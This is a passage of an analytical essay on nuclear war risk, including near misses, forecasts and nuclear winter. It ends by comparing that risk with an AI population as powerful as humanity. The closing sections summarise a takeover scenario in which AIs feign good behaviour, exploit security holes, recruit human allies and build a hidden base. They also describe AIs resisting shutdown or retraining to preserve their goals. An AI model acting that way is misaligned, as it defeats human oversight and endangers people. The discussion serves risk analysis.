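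The paper also lists 60 historical incidents and sorts them by scenario. It does not calculate a rate, because that would require judging how close each incident came to war, and historians disagree about that. Counting the incidents would not give a usable rate either. Six of the 60 date from the weeks of the Cuban crisis and its immediate aftermath, including the submarine B-59 and the disputed Okinawa order. The list also includes the Islamic State's attempt to buy "red mercury", a nuclear material that does not exist. American incidents are probably over-represented because the United States is comparatively open about its mistakes.

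Three later entries involve the fear of an attack that was not happening, and Hellman's Cuban model leaves out all of them. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite indicated that a missile was on its way from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly took it for a false alarm and did not report it to his superiors. The satellite had picked up sunlight reflected off clouds. Even if Petrov had reported the warning, his superiors would still have had to believe it and order a launch, so the incident tested only the first safeguard. But that safeguard relied on one man's hunch, and a different officer might have passed the warning on.

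Six weeks later, NATO rehearsed a nuclear attack in western Europe in the exercise Able Archer 83. Soviet leaders already feared an American first strike, and their intelligence services watched for signs that the exercise was cover for one. The Soviets moved leaders to a bunker and put nuclear bombers on runway alert. Robert Gates, a former US Secretary of Defense whom Hellman quotes, called it "one of the potentially most dangerous episodes of the Cold War." Historians still dispute how alarmed Soviet leaders were. A frightened government might well put bombers on alert with no intention of using them first, so the known Soviet moves do not show how close the Soviet Union came to attacking.

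On 25 January 1995 Russian radar detected a rocket carrying scientific instruments off the northern coast of Norway. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but nobody had told the radar crews, and the rocket's flight resembled that of a submarine-launched missile meant to explode at high altitude and blind Russian radar ahead of a larger attack. Russian nuclear forces went on full alert, and President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated the case used to authorise a launch. Russian satellites detected no further missiles, and the alarm ended. Baum and colleagues write that Russia nearly launched its weapons, but their account also fits a milder reading, in which the warning reached the president and a second set of sensors then correctly showed no attack.

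### What forecasters expect

Another approach is to ask informed people to estimate the total probability directly instead of working through the chain. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a survey for the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert gave this a 5 percent chance and the median superforecaster 1 percent. A sample of the American public gave 10 percent.

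Spread over about twenty years, these come to roughly 0.25, 0.05 and 0.5 percent a year. All three lie within Hellman's range for full-scale war, but that range is so wide that the agreement means little. The events also differ, since ten million deaths is far more than one torpedo would cause but only about an eightieth of the threshold for a global catastrophe.

Earlier surveys show how much the estimate depends on how the event is defined. In the 2005 Lugar Survey, 79 security experts estimated the chance of any nuclear attack within ten years. Their median answer was 20 percent, equivalent to 2.2 percent a year. No attack occurred in that period. In 1997, eleven nuclear experts estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would be used in combat by 2047, and their median answer was equivalent to about 0.7 percent a year.

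The 2024 forecasts also suggest how much a model based on a single trigger leaves out. Participants thought war between Russia and NATO was the most likely cause of a nuclear catastrophe, but they spread the risk fairly evenly over five rivalries, including those between India and Pakistan and between China and the United States. The median expert put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 at 25 percent and estimated that an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. An accidental nuclear explosion, which accounts for two of the fourteen scenarios in the Baum model, did not change the median forecast.

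There seems to be no newer round of the survey. *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025), Harvard Kennedy School's notice for a seminar on an article based on the survey, gives the same medians.

These are the best available forecasts of the total, but nobody can check their calibration in the usual way. Superforecasters are identified by their record on many questions that resolve within months or a few years, and no such record exists for nuclear war. Most of the participants also came from the United States or western Europe, with very few from East Asia, eastern Europe or the Middle East.

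### Fragility or working safeguards

All these estimates take near misses into account, either as terms in a model or as events that forecasters remember. But near misses can be read as signs of fragility or as evidence that the safeguards work. The French analyst Bruno Tertrais, cited by Baum and colleagues, argued in *On the Brink, Really?* (2017) that no incident since the Second World War came close to nuclear war. Sagan drew the opposite lesson from many of the same incidents. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and in a debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who thought deterrence made nuclear war nearly impossible, Sagan stressed accidents, false alarms and unintended escalation.

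Counting near misses is not enough to establish the yearly probability of nuclear war. The rate of war is the rate of dangerous incidents multiplied by the chance that an incident ends in war. Each newly discovered near miss raises the estimated rate of incidents but, because it ended safely, lowers the estimated chance of war per incident. Suppose we start by treating every value of that chance from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After n incidents with no war, the chance that the next one ends in war is then 1/(n + 2). Ten near misses in 72 years therefore imply a war rate of 1.2 percent a year, and sixty imply only 1.3 percent. The level of about 1 percent comes mostly from the starting assumption, so it does not support Hellman's figure.

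How far each incident went is much more informative. Hellman compares nuclear deterrence to the Concorde, which had never had a fatal crash before July 2000. That month a tyre burst on the runway and ruptured a fuel tank, and the fuel caught fire and the plane crashed. Concorde tyres had been failing ten to a hundred times as often as those on slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the Concorde failures had pierced a fuel tank. Anyone who studied these partial failures could have seen the danger before the crash.

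The Concorde's engineers could count many burst tyres under similar conditions, whereas nuclear incidents are few and all different. Still, asking what stopped each one is a start. These are false alarms from the list of Baum and colleagues:

| Year | What went wrong | What ended the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | American radar in Greenland took the rising moon for Soviet missiles | No other sign of attack, and Khrushchev was visiting New York |
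| 1961 | A failed switch cut off the Greenland radar and air defence headquarters | The crew of an airborne bomber made contact with the radar site |
| 1962 | Radar operators reported a missile heading for Florida | The time of impact passed with no explosion |
| 1979 | A technician loaded a training tape into a live warning computer | Radars and satellites showed nothing |
| 1980 | A faulty computer chip triggered repeated alerts | Other warning systems showed nothing |
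| 1983 | A Soviet satellite mistook sunlight for a missile | Petrov's judgement |
| 1995 | Russian radar crews took a research rocket for a missile | Satellites saw no further launches |

In 1979, 1980 and 1995, independent sensors contradicted the false alarms as intended, which supports Tertrais. The alarm of October 1962 supports Sagan, because the crisis itself had weakened the safeguards. The facility that should have warned the radar operators about a passing satellite had been given other work because of the crisis, and the radars that could have checked the report were not running. Nothing in the system corrected the error before the supposed moment of impact.

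That case also shows a problem with multiplying probabilities. If two safeguards each fail one time in a hundred, and their failures are independent, both fail together one time in ten thousand. But a crisis can weaken several safeguards at once by diverting staff, raising alert levels and making an attack seem more plausible. Multiplying their average failure rates will then understate the chance that they all fail together.

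False alarms in calm years are mostly evidence that safeguards work, while those during a crisis are better evidence of fragility. The yearly risk therefore depends much more on how often severe crises occur than on how often equipment fails. Hellman similarly guesses that the worst month of the Cuban crisis carried more than 10 percent of all the risk in the 66 years after 1955. He still uses a constant rate for the future because nobody knows when the next such month will come. That is reasonable for a forecast over a century, but for any particular year the rate will usually be too high and occasionally far too low.

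### Does survival hide the true rate?

All the historical evidence may be skewed because only survivors can examine it. If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it, and that may be the only reason the record looks reassuring.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) developed this argument for asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural disasters. It concluded that observed frequencies systematically understate the rate of catastrophes that would leave no observers. Baum and colleagues apply the idea to nuclear war and say it suggests a higher risk than the record does.

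A numerical example from the 2010 paper illustrates the supposed effect. Suppose each period has a 50 percent chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and humanity survives one eruption in ten. A period then has a 5 percent chance of a survivable eruption, a 45 percent chance of a fatal one and a 50 percent chance of none. Of every 55 periods that humanity survives, 5 have an eruption, so the survivors' geological record would show eruptions in one period in eleven, although the true rate is 5.5 times higher.

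In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) accepts this arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The survivors' evidence includes both the number of eruptions they find and the fact that they are alive. If eruptions occurred in one period out of two, humanity would almost certainly have died out already.

Extending the example to a record of eleven periods with one eruption illustrates the reply. The chance of surviving all eleven periods is about 1 in 700 if the true eruption rate is one in two, and about 2 in 5 if the rate is one in eleven. Among survivors, a record with a single eruption is about four times as likely under the high rate as under the low rate. But survival is about 280 times as likely under the low rate, so the combined evidence favours the low rate by about 72 to 1.

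That is exactly what the record would imply if nobody's survival had been at stake. The reason is visible in the formula for the chance of finding k eruptions in n periods, none of them fatal:

[n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k) × q^k

Here p is the chance of an eruption in each period and q is the chance of surviving one. The chance of surviving all k eruptions, q^k, does not depend on p. It therefore reduces the probability of the evidence by the same factor for every possible eruption rate, and the best estimate of p remains the observed frequency, k/n.

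Survivorship bias is still an error in other settings. If a researcher seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet, their long lives are weak evidence about the diet, because the researcher chose them for being old. If the researcher had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be strong evidence. Thomas argues that humanity's position is like the second case in the relevant respect. A Martian who had watched from a safe distance, and could have seen the Earth destroyed, would draw the same conclusion from this history as people on Earth would.

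Thomas's reply rests on the disputable principle that people should match their expectations to known chances, even when the outcome affects how many people will ever exist. Some theories of how to reason about one's own place in the world imply otherwise. Thomas expects disagreement here, but answers that under such theories, judging the odds of even a simple coin toss could require a view about the size of future populations, which seems a serious drawback. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on an online forum, also concludes that the naive estimate is probably sound, though its author admits to a high chance of having missed something.

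The dispute matters less for nuclear war than it first appears to, because the anthropic shadow hides only wars that leave nobody to study the record. Suppose nine nuclear wars in ten would leave someone to study it. Then even if Ćirković and colleagues were right, the correction would raise a low estimated rate by only about 11 percent, which is trivial compared with the other uncertainties.

Survival can therefore count as ordinary evidence, but 64 years without nuclear war since the Cuban crisis do not narrow the range much. If the yearly risk were 10 percent, the chance of getting this far without a nuclear war would have been less than 1 in 500. At 1 percent a year the chance would be 53 percent, and at 0.1 percent it would be 94 percent. The evidence therefore favors 0.1 percent over 1 percent by a factor of less than two.

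## How much of humanity a nuclear war could kill

A yearly probability of nuclear war is a poor measure of danger without an estimate of the death toll. In 1962, one nuclear torpedo fired at a destroyer might have killed a few hundred sailors, while an attack on every large city in the Soviet Union and China would have killed hundreds of millions of people.

### What the planners expected in 1962

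At the peak of the crisis, the United States had about 3,500 nuclear weapons ready to use on command and the Soviet Union had perhaps 300 to 500, according to Kristensen and Norris in *Cuban Missile Crisis*. The full stockpiles were more than 25,500 American warheads, most of them battlefield weapons, and about 3,350 Soviet warheads. Norris (2012), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, puts the combined yield of the 3,500 ready American weapons at about 6,300 megatons, or some 420,000 Hiroshima bombs.

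Apart from its missiles in Cuba, the Soviet Union could reach the United States with only about 42 intercontinental missiles and 160 bombers, and the bombers would have had to get past American and Canadian air defences. Norris estimates that a one-megaton warhead from Cuba would have killed hundreds of thousands of people in a city such as Washington or New Orleans. More than 550 other Soviet missiles had shorter ranges, and many were probably aimed at Europe.

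The American plan for all-out war was the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP. In June 1961 the Joint Chiefs estimated that its full force would kill 108 million people in the Soviet Union, about half the population, and 104 million in China. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) traces these numbers to the planners' demand to be 95 percent sure of destroying the targets that most threatened the United States, which meant hitting some with two or more weapons. The full force would also have struck 295 Soviet cities.

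Daniel Ellsberg, a former Pentagon consultant, gives a much higher estimate in *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts* (2009). In the spring of 1961 he drafted a question, which the White House sent to the Joint Chiefs in Kennedy's name, asking how many people the war plan would kill in the Soviet Union and China. They answered 275 million at once, rising to 325 million within six months. A second answer added roughly 100 million deaths in eastern Europe, at least 100 million in neutral countries near the Soviet bloc, and up to 100 million in western Europe if the wind carried fallout there, for a total of about 600 million. William Burr (2023), who works on these records at the National Security Archive, notes that the document has not turned up. The 600 million therefore rests on Ellsberg's account, while a declassified report supports the lower figure of 212 million for the Soviet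 Union and China.

Ellsberg's total left out deaths from Soviet weapons. It also left out deaths from fire, because military planners found fire harder to predict than blast or fallout. Ellsberg argues that fire would have killed the most people, and that the American attack alone would have killed a billion people or more.

In July 1961, Kennedy heard a briefing on a hypothetical Soviet surprise attack in the autumn of 1963 that would kill 48 to 71 million Americans outright, according to the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014). He may have had this briefing in mind when he remarked to his secretary of state, "And we call ourselves the human race." American losses in October 1962 would probably have been lower, because American forces were already on alert. The hypothetical attack also opened with missiles launched from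 submarines, which by Norris's count the Soviet Union could not yet fire at the United States in 1962.

The world then had about 3.1 billion people, so a global catastrophe meant about 310 million deaths. The Joint Chiefs' estimate of 212 million is lower, but it excludes deaths in western Europe and the United States. With those deaths and the effects of fire included, the toll of an all-out war would very probably have exceeded 310 million. These estimates also depend on the United States destroying China's cities whether or not China was fighting, as Ellsberg says the plan required. They are based on the plan for the fiscal year that ended in June 1962, so they are only a guide to the scale of a war that October.

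Even a billion deaths would have left two billion people alive. The Soviet Union had too few long-range weapons to destroy more than part of the world, and neither side had much reason to bomb most of Africa, Latin America or southern Asia. If blast, fire and fallout had been the only dangers, the human species would almost certainly have survived.

### From burning cities to famine

SIPRI counted 12,187 nuclear warheads worldwide in January 2026, less than half the American and Soviet total in 1962. Russia has 5,420 of them and the United States 5,042, according to SIPRI's *Forces nucléaires mondiales* (2026). About 4,000 warheads are deployed on missiles and at air bases, and more than 2,000 of these are on high alert.

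A team of climate, crop and fishery modellers estimated in 2022 that a war with 4,400 weapons would kill 360 million people directly. That is about 5 percent of the population they used, so the bombs alone would not cause a global catastrophe by the 10 percent threshold. Most of the deaths in their model come from nuclear winter, the cooling that could follow when cities burn. It would take several steps:

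1. The heat of an explosion sets fire to buildings several kilometres away, and the blast starts more fires by wrecking what it does not ignite. With enough fuel and the right weather, the separate fires merge into a firestorm that drives a strong column of hot air upwards.
2. The column carries soot. In the lower atmosphere, rain washes most of it out within weeks. In the stratosphere, above the weather, it can stay for years. Sunlight also heats the soot and the air around it, which lifts it higher still.
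3. The soot spreads around the world and blocks sunlight. The land cools quickly and the oceans more slowly, and rainfall declines.
4. Crops ripen late or die of cold, with the worst losses in the northern countries that grow much of the world's grain.
5. Governments stop exporting food, stores run out, and people starve in countries that took no part in the war.

The team modelled six wars, five between India and Pakistan and one involving the United States, its allies, Russia and China.

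| Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | Weapons | Power of each (kilotons) | Direct deaths (millions) | People without food after two years (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 | 255 |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 | 926 |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 | 1,426 |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 | 2,081 |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 | 2,512 |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 | 5,341 |

Production of the main crops falls by 7 percent in the smallest war and by about 90 percent in the largest, where 80 percent of humanity has no food by the end of the second year. If these figures are right, a war between two regional powers with a few hundred weapons could be a global catastrophe, with most deaths occurring far from the fighting.

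The famine depends almost as much on people's choices as on the weather. The table's estimates are for a world in which international food trade stops and people eat half of the grain they now feed to livestock. Under those conditions, a war that produced 47 million tonnes of soot could starve 2.5 billion people. If people instead ate all of the livestock grain, wasted no food at home and shared food equally around the world, there would in principle be enough for everyone. Equal sharing is unlikely after a nuclear war, but some trade might well continue.

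### How much soot would rise

Scientists broadly agree that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet a great deal, but they disagree about how much a nuclear war would put there. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan. They found that most of the soot stayed too low to do lasting harm to the climate. The climate scientists Alan Robock and Owen Toon objected that the simulated city contained far too little flammable material. The 2022 famine figures come from Robock and Toon's side of this dispute.

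Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that since the 1980s university scientists have mostly predicted severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. The laboratories have a stake in the answer, because a country that would starve after its own successful attack cannot credibly threaten to strike first. Ross adds that the university scientists also had political aims, since they wanted to warn the public about nuclear war. These motives are a reason to check both sides' assumptions, but knowing them does not settle how much fuel a modern city holds or how high its smoke would rise.

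Wildfires have confirmed an important part of the theory. After large fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020, sunlight heated the smoke, which rose high into the stratosphere and stayed there for months. But those fires put at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, and the estimate for the smallest war in the table assumes 250 times as much.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review requested by the US Congress, ran no models of its own and did not consider fallout. It found the greatest uncertainty in how cities would burn and how societies would respond, and much less in how the climate would react to a given amount of soot. It concluded that these uncertainties prevent anyone from calculating precise outcomes for a given war. A United Nations panel is due to report on the same subject in 2027.

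The famine model's worst case, five billion deaths, is closer to an upper limit than to a central estimate, because it requires a very large war, a great deal of soot and a complete end to the food trade. The war in that scenario uses 4,400 warheads, more than are now deployed in the whole world. The review's largest scenario is an exchange of 2,000, on the assumption that each side would use about half of its stockpile. The committee allows that the real number could be considerably higher, so 4,400 is possible.

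The same uncertainty applies to 1962. Nobody knew about nuclear winter then, so no official estimate includes it. If burning cities send up as much soot as Robock and Toon believe, fires in 295 Soviet cities and in many Chinese, European and American ones could have starved more people than the weapons would have killed directly.

### Would anyone be left to rebuild?

In the famine model, even the largest war leaves enough food for a billion people or more. That is roughly the world's population in 1800, when Britain was already industrialising. Australia would do best, because its wheat harvest would shrink only a little or even grow, and New Zealand would also suffer less than most countries. Both would probably have to cope with large numbers of refugees.

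Extinction would require far more deaths than that. A few thousand people might be enough to keep the species going, so a war would have to kill, directly or indirectly, about 99.9999 percent of humanity. Societies have also survived enormous losses. The Black Death killed up to half the people in parts of Europe, and war and disease killed up to 90 percent in sixteenth-century Mesoamerica, but people in both regions went on farming and living in towns. These precedents are only moderately reassuring, because neither region faced years of failed summers or the collapse of the rest of the world at the same time.

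In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord gives a similar reason for not having rated the existential risk from nuclear war higher. He writes that there is no known scientific pathway from an all-out war with current arsenals to human extinction, and no solid story about how such a war could permanently end civilisation.

The physicist Max Tegmark (2015), in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, is less confident. He cites a simulation of a war between the United States and Russia in which the main farming regions cool by about 20 degrees Celsius for the first two summers, and by about half as much even ten years later. Given the uncertainties, Tegmark sees no basis for claiming that today's arsenals are small enough to guarantee that most humans would survive. That is a fair criticism of anyone who offers such a guarantee, but it does not contradict Ord, because the death of most humans, though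 it would be the worst disaster in history, would still leave a great many survivors.

Survival might not lead to recovery, however. Earlier generations have used up much of the coal, oil and ore that was easy to reach, so a second industrial revolution could be harder than the first. Specialised skills could die out while people struggled to find food. Hostile states might survive with some of their weapons and fight again, and a new disease could strike when nobody could respond to it. Any of these could delay recovery by centuries. They seem less likely to prevent it for ever, since the survivors would also inherit libraries and the refined metal in the ruins, and the soot would clear, leaving them plenty of time to rebuild.

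A more serious worry is that Ord's statement covers only known pathways. Scientists did not describe nuclear winter until the 1980s, about four decades after the first bomb, so in 1962 there was no known pathway from a nuclear war to worldwide famine either. Other effects may still be undiscovered, and the National Academies list several known ones that scientists understand poorly, including ozone loss, the response of ecosystems to sudden cold, and the possibility that spreading ice would reflect enough sunlight to bring on long-lasting ice-age conditions. None of these has been shown to cause extinction, but together they are a good reason not to put the chance at zero.

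Ord also warns that arsenals are likely to grow, perhaps by a lot, which would weaken the argument from their current size. SIPRI likewise expects the long decline in warhead numbers to reverse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. More warheads might not cause proportionally more cooling, because the loss of sunlight may level off once the smoke is thick enough, according to the National Academies. But they would allow attacks on more countries, including some that might otherwise be refuges. The world had about 63,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, so arsenals could grow a lot before reaching even their old peak.

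The Cuban Missile Crisis therefore came close to causing a global catastrophe, but it is doubtful that it came close to causing human extinction. If the crisis had a 10 percent chance of becoming a full-scale war, and such a war had a 1 percent chance of ending the species, the chance of extinction that month was one in a thousand. Both percentages are only illustrations, and nobody has a sound basis for estimating the second. The risk that an AI agent would kill a tenth of humanity should be compared with the 10 percent chance of war, and the risk that it would kill everyone with the one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction.

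## The risk from an agent equal to humanity

For the United States, the danger in October 1962 came from another agent, the Soviet Union, which had its own goals, hid its plans and could have ruined the country. The Soviet Union faced the same danger from the United States. The crisis counts toward the baseline risk because both sides were human, but it is also the best-documented case of danger between equals.

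If an AI population became humanity's equal and behaved just as the Soviet Union did, humanity would have one more superpower standoff to survive, so total risk would rise. The risk from the AI alone might still be smaller than the baseline, which covers every human rivalry. But peace held in 1962 partly because the two sides were alike. Each had cities to lose, leaders who did not want to die and a population that could not live without farmland, whereas an AI population might have none of these.

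### Why rational rivals fight

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should be some peaceful division that both would prefer to fighting. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives an example in which two sides each have a 50 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 percent of what is at stake. Fighting would get each side 40 percent on average, so both would do better with any peaceful split that gives each more than that.

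In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) asks why rational governments would miss such a deal. One answer is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and has reasons to bluff or to hide what it knows. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at even. Japan could not correct the mistake, because Russia would not have believed a boast, and explaining the war plan would have ruined the plan.

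The tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba fit this pattern closely. They might have deterred an invasion if Washington had known about them, but Moscow kept them secret, so they had no deterrent effect.

Fearon's other main answer is that the two sides may be unable to make binding promises. A deal can suit both sides when they make it but later give one of them a reason to break it, and there is no world government to enforce it. Khrushchev could not have gone to a court to enforce Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba. The settlement held partly because each side could watch the other carry out much of it. Time pressure made the crisis more dangerous, because the American position would weaken as the missiles came closer to readiness, which was an argument for bombing them at once.

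Fearon's theory treats each state as a single rational mind, so it accounts only for the risks that leaders ran knowingly. It does not cover the submarine B-59, the U-2 lost over Siberia or the generals who shot down another U-2 without asking Moscow. Accidents and disobedience add to those risks, and an AI population could bring both kinds of danger.

### When one side is growing

In 1914, German leaders accepted a serious risk of war partly because they feared Russia's growing strength. In a preventive war like this, the side losing ground fights while it still has a good chance of winning. Fearon argues that the underlying problem is again one of promises, as the earlier example illustrates.

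Suppose humans and an AI population are evenly matched now, but in a year the humans' chance of winning will fall to 10 percent. Fighting now is worth 40 percent of the total value to the humans. Fighting later would bring them only 8 percent of the value remaining then, so the AIs would never have to offer them much more than that. If the first year accounts for a tenth of the total value, the AIs could give the humans all of it and the humans would still end up with only about 17 percent. The humans therefore do better by attacking now, although a permanent even split would leave both sides better off than war. The AIs could promise such a split, but nothing would make them keep the promise once they were stronger.

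The humans in this example could fear the AI population without expecting it to attack. Fearon stresses that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later. An AI population that never attacked could still end up setting the terms on energy, land and law.

The speed of the shift in power matters a great deal. If about 35 percent of the value came before the shift, the AIs could offer the humans enough to make waiting worthwhile. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) traces preventive war, surprise attack and fights over strategic territory to the same cause, a large and rapid shift in power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this reasoning to states that race to build AI, and it applies equally to the AIs themselves.

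How destructive a war would be matters just as much. If it would destroy 95 percent of everything, attacking now would get the humans only 2.5 percent, and they would do better to wait. This is deterrence in bargaining terms, and the Cold War supports it. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had caught up from far behind to rough parity in long-range nuclear weapons, and the United States had not attacked to prevent it.

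Whether the same restraint would hold between humans and AIs depends on what each could do to the other. If humans could shut down the data centres without much harm to themselves, they would be tempted to strike early, and a far-sighted AI would expect this. Even if the number of AIs were growing, each model might face replacement within months, so a model acting to preserve its goals would also have a reason to act soon.

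Advantages from striking first add to the problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise. Fearon's condition for a peace that can hold is:

p(A strikes first) − p(A strikes second) ≤ cost to A + cost to B

Here p is A's chance of winning, and each side's losses from war are expressed as shares of what is at stake. Suppose the AIs would win 70 percent of the time if they struck first and 40 percent if the humans did. The gap is 30 points, so combined losses of 20 percent would be too small to keep the peace, while losses of 60 percent would be enough. Fearon doubts that this problem causes many wars by itself, since even the leaders of July 1914 did not reason quite this way. The problem mostly makes other disputes harder to settle.

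The rising side can sometimes help by limiting its own growth. In older European politics, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. An AI population could likewise accept a limit on its computer chips, which inspectors could count. Inspectors would find it much harder to measure software improvements, which Cold Takes expects AIs to use to run more copies on the same machines.

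A related risk is that concessions to the AIs, such as computing power, can strengthen them in the next negotiation. Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands in 1939 partly out of a similar fear that he would use them to demand more.

### Thirty-six pairs or forty-five

Another way to think about the risk from a new power is to count the pairs of powers that could go to war. With n powers there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The nine states with nuclear weapons form 36 pairs, and a tenth power would bring the number to 45. If every pair were equally dangerous, the risk of war would rise by a quarter.

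The assumption that every pair of nuclear powers carries equal risk is a poor one, because war between India and Pakistan is more likely than war between Britain and France. The forecasters surveyed by Williams and colleagues attributed most of the risk to five rivalries. Suppose those five account for a total risk of 1 percent a year, or 0.2 percent each. A tenth power on good terms with everyone would add nothing. One bitter rivalry would add 0.2 percentage points, and bitter rivalries with all nine would add 1.8, which is more than the whole existing risk. Counting every pair as equally risky gives an increase of 0.25 percentage points in all three cases.

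A newcomer can also change relations within the existing pairs. A common enemy might bring Washington and Beijing together, or each might try to recruit the AIs against the other. The number of pairs also depends on what makes a population of AIs one agent. A million copies that act together count as one agent and add nine pairs. A hundred independent groups of AIs would bring the total to 5,886, but that total wouldn't be useful because most of the groups would have neither the means nor a reason to fight a nuclear state.

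Waltz and Sagan debated how new nuclear powers affect the danger of war. Waltz argued that more of them may be better, because a few warheads that can survive an attack are enough to threaten an enemy's cities, and leaders become careful when they understand that no ordinary quarrel is worth losing those cities. Sagan replied that leaders share control of the weapons with military organisations, whose officers may favour preventive war, leave their forces exposed to attack or let accidents happen. He argued that a new nuclear state may lack the civilian control and experience to prevent this.

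Both found evidence for their views in South Asia. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed the dividing line in Kashmir and started a war. It stayed small, as Waltz would expect, but nuclear weapons had not prevented it. October 1962 also fits both accounts, since the leaders grew more cautious while their submarines and aircraft were repeatedly involved in dangerous incidents.

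An AI population might fit Waltz's theory better than some governments do, if it weighed costs accurately and controlled its own forces. The caution Waltz predicts also requires that the AI population have something it cannot bear to lose. But it would be the least experienced power in history, and nobody would know its typical mistakes until it made them, so Sagan's worry seems more serious here.

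### Deutsch: new people, old dangers

The physicist David Deutsch rejects the idea that human-level AI would be a new kind of threat. The argument concerns artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning an AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. It has four main steps:

1. A program with that range would be able to create new explanations, and anything that can do so is a person.
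2. All people are capable of the same kinds of thought, so an AGI could be faster than a human but not intelligent in some fundamentally higher way.
3. People become dangerous through bad ideas, and criticism can correct ideas.
4. AGIs would therefore be dangerous in the ways that people are, and the remedy is the same open society that works for people.

Deutsch defended the second step on the Dwarkesh Podcast. *Creative blocks* argues that one exceptionally creative person has always been able to do enormous harm, and that the contest between good and evil ideas does not depend on the hardware they run on. On this view, trying to control what an AGI thinks would make matters worse. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* summarizes a talk by Deutsch as saying that such control would be slavery, and that slaves have good reason to rebel.

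Even if every step is right, the conclusion is less comforting than it sounds. An AGI population as powerful as humanity and as dangerous as people are would pose a risk about as large as the baseline, and people built the bomb and nearly used it during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Deutsch could answer that more creative people also solve more problems, but that claim concerns the total question and needs its own evidence.

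The argument also covers only AGIs that are people. Deutsch thinks AGI is nowhere near, and told The Spectator that language models are not the way to reach it. If that is right, the argument would not cover a language model that could plan, write software and run a company. Such a model could be powerful and misaligned while lacking the openness to criticism that Deutsch relies on.

### Karnofsky: defeat by numbers

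Karnofsky argues that human-level skill, huge numbers and a coordinated effort to overthrow humanity would be enough for AIs to win. His argument does not depend on whether AIs are people.

Much of Cold Takes answers the objection that humans could switch off the servers. In its scenario, the AIs would behave well while companies spread them through the economy. They could recruit human allies with money, threats or sincere promises, and the allies could rent buildings and computers in their own names. Or the AIs could find security holes in a company's systems and make it look as if they were still doing their jobs. Either route could give them a safe base, which could grow and develop weapons until governments hesitated to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. Karnofsky compares the AIs to rebels who avoid hopeless fights and wait for a chance to rise together.

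Each step is possible, though the plan needs a great many AIs to keep a secret from people who are looking for it. The argument also covers only what AIs could do, not how likely they would be to try. Still, it removes one reason for comfort, because an agent equal to humanity could win without being a genius.

The middle of this scenario looks a lot like the Cold War. A hidden base that could survive an attack and retaliate would give the AIs a second-strike capability, as missile submarines do for a state. If the AIs kept growing from there, humans would become relatively weaker and would have a reason to strike before the base became too strong.

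### Salib and Goldstein: a dilemma that trade could ease

Salib and Goldstein, a legal scholar and a philosopher, assume that AIs will have some goals that conflict with human ones. They concentrate on AIs of moderate power, which are strong enough to have some chance of escaping human control but would run real risks in a war. This is close to a coequal agent. Their model gives each side two choices, with illustrative payoffs:

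| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans leave AIs alone** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

A human attack here includes shutting down an AI or retraining it to have different goals. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side scores higher by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have gotten 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Salib and Goldstein argue that the law makes this worse because AIs are property. A company that replaces a partly misaligned system keeps the benefit, while everyone shares the risk that the system fights back.

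Threats of punishment would not help, since an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. A legal right not to be shut down would not help much either. Any benefit to AIs would be an equal loss to humans, so AIs would expect humans to cancel the right when that became convenient.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which corporations already have. Humans could then sell computing power to an AI in return for something such as a cure for a cancer. No court could enforce a treaty against extermination, because the exterminated side could not sue, but courts can enforce millions of ordinary bargains. In the table, a side gains 2,000 by attacking a peaceful partner. If trade were worth more than that to each side, neither would want to attack a partner that it expected to remain peaceful.

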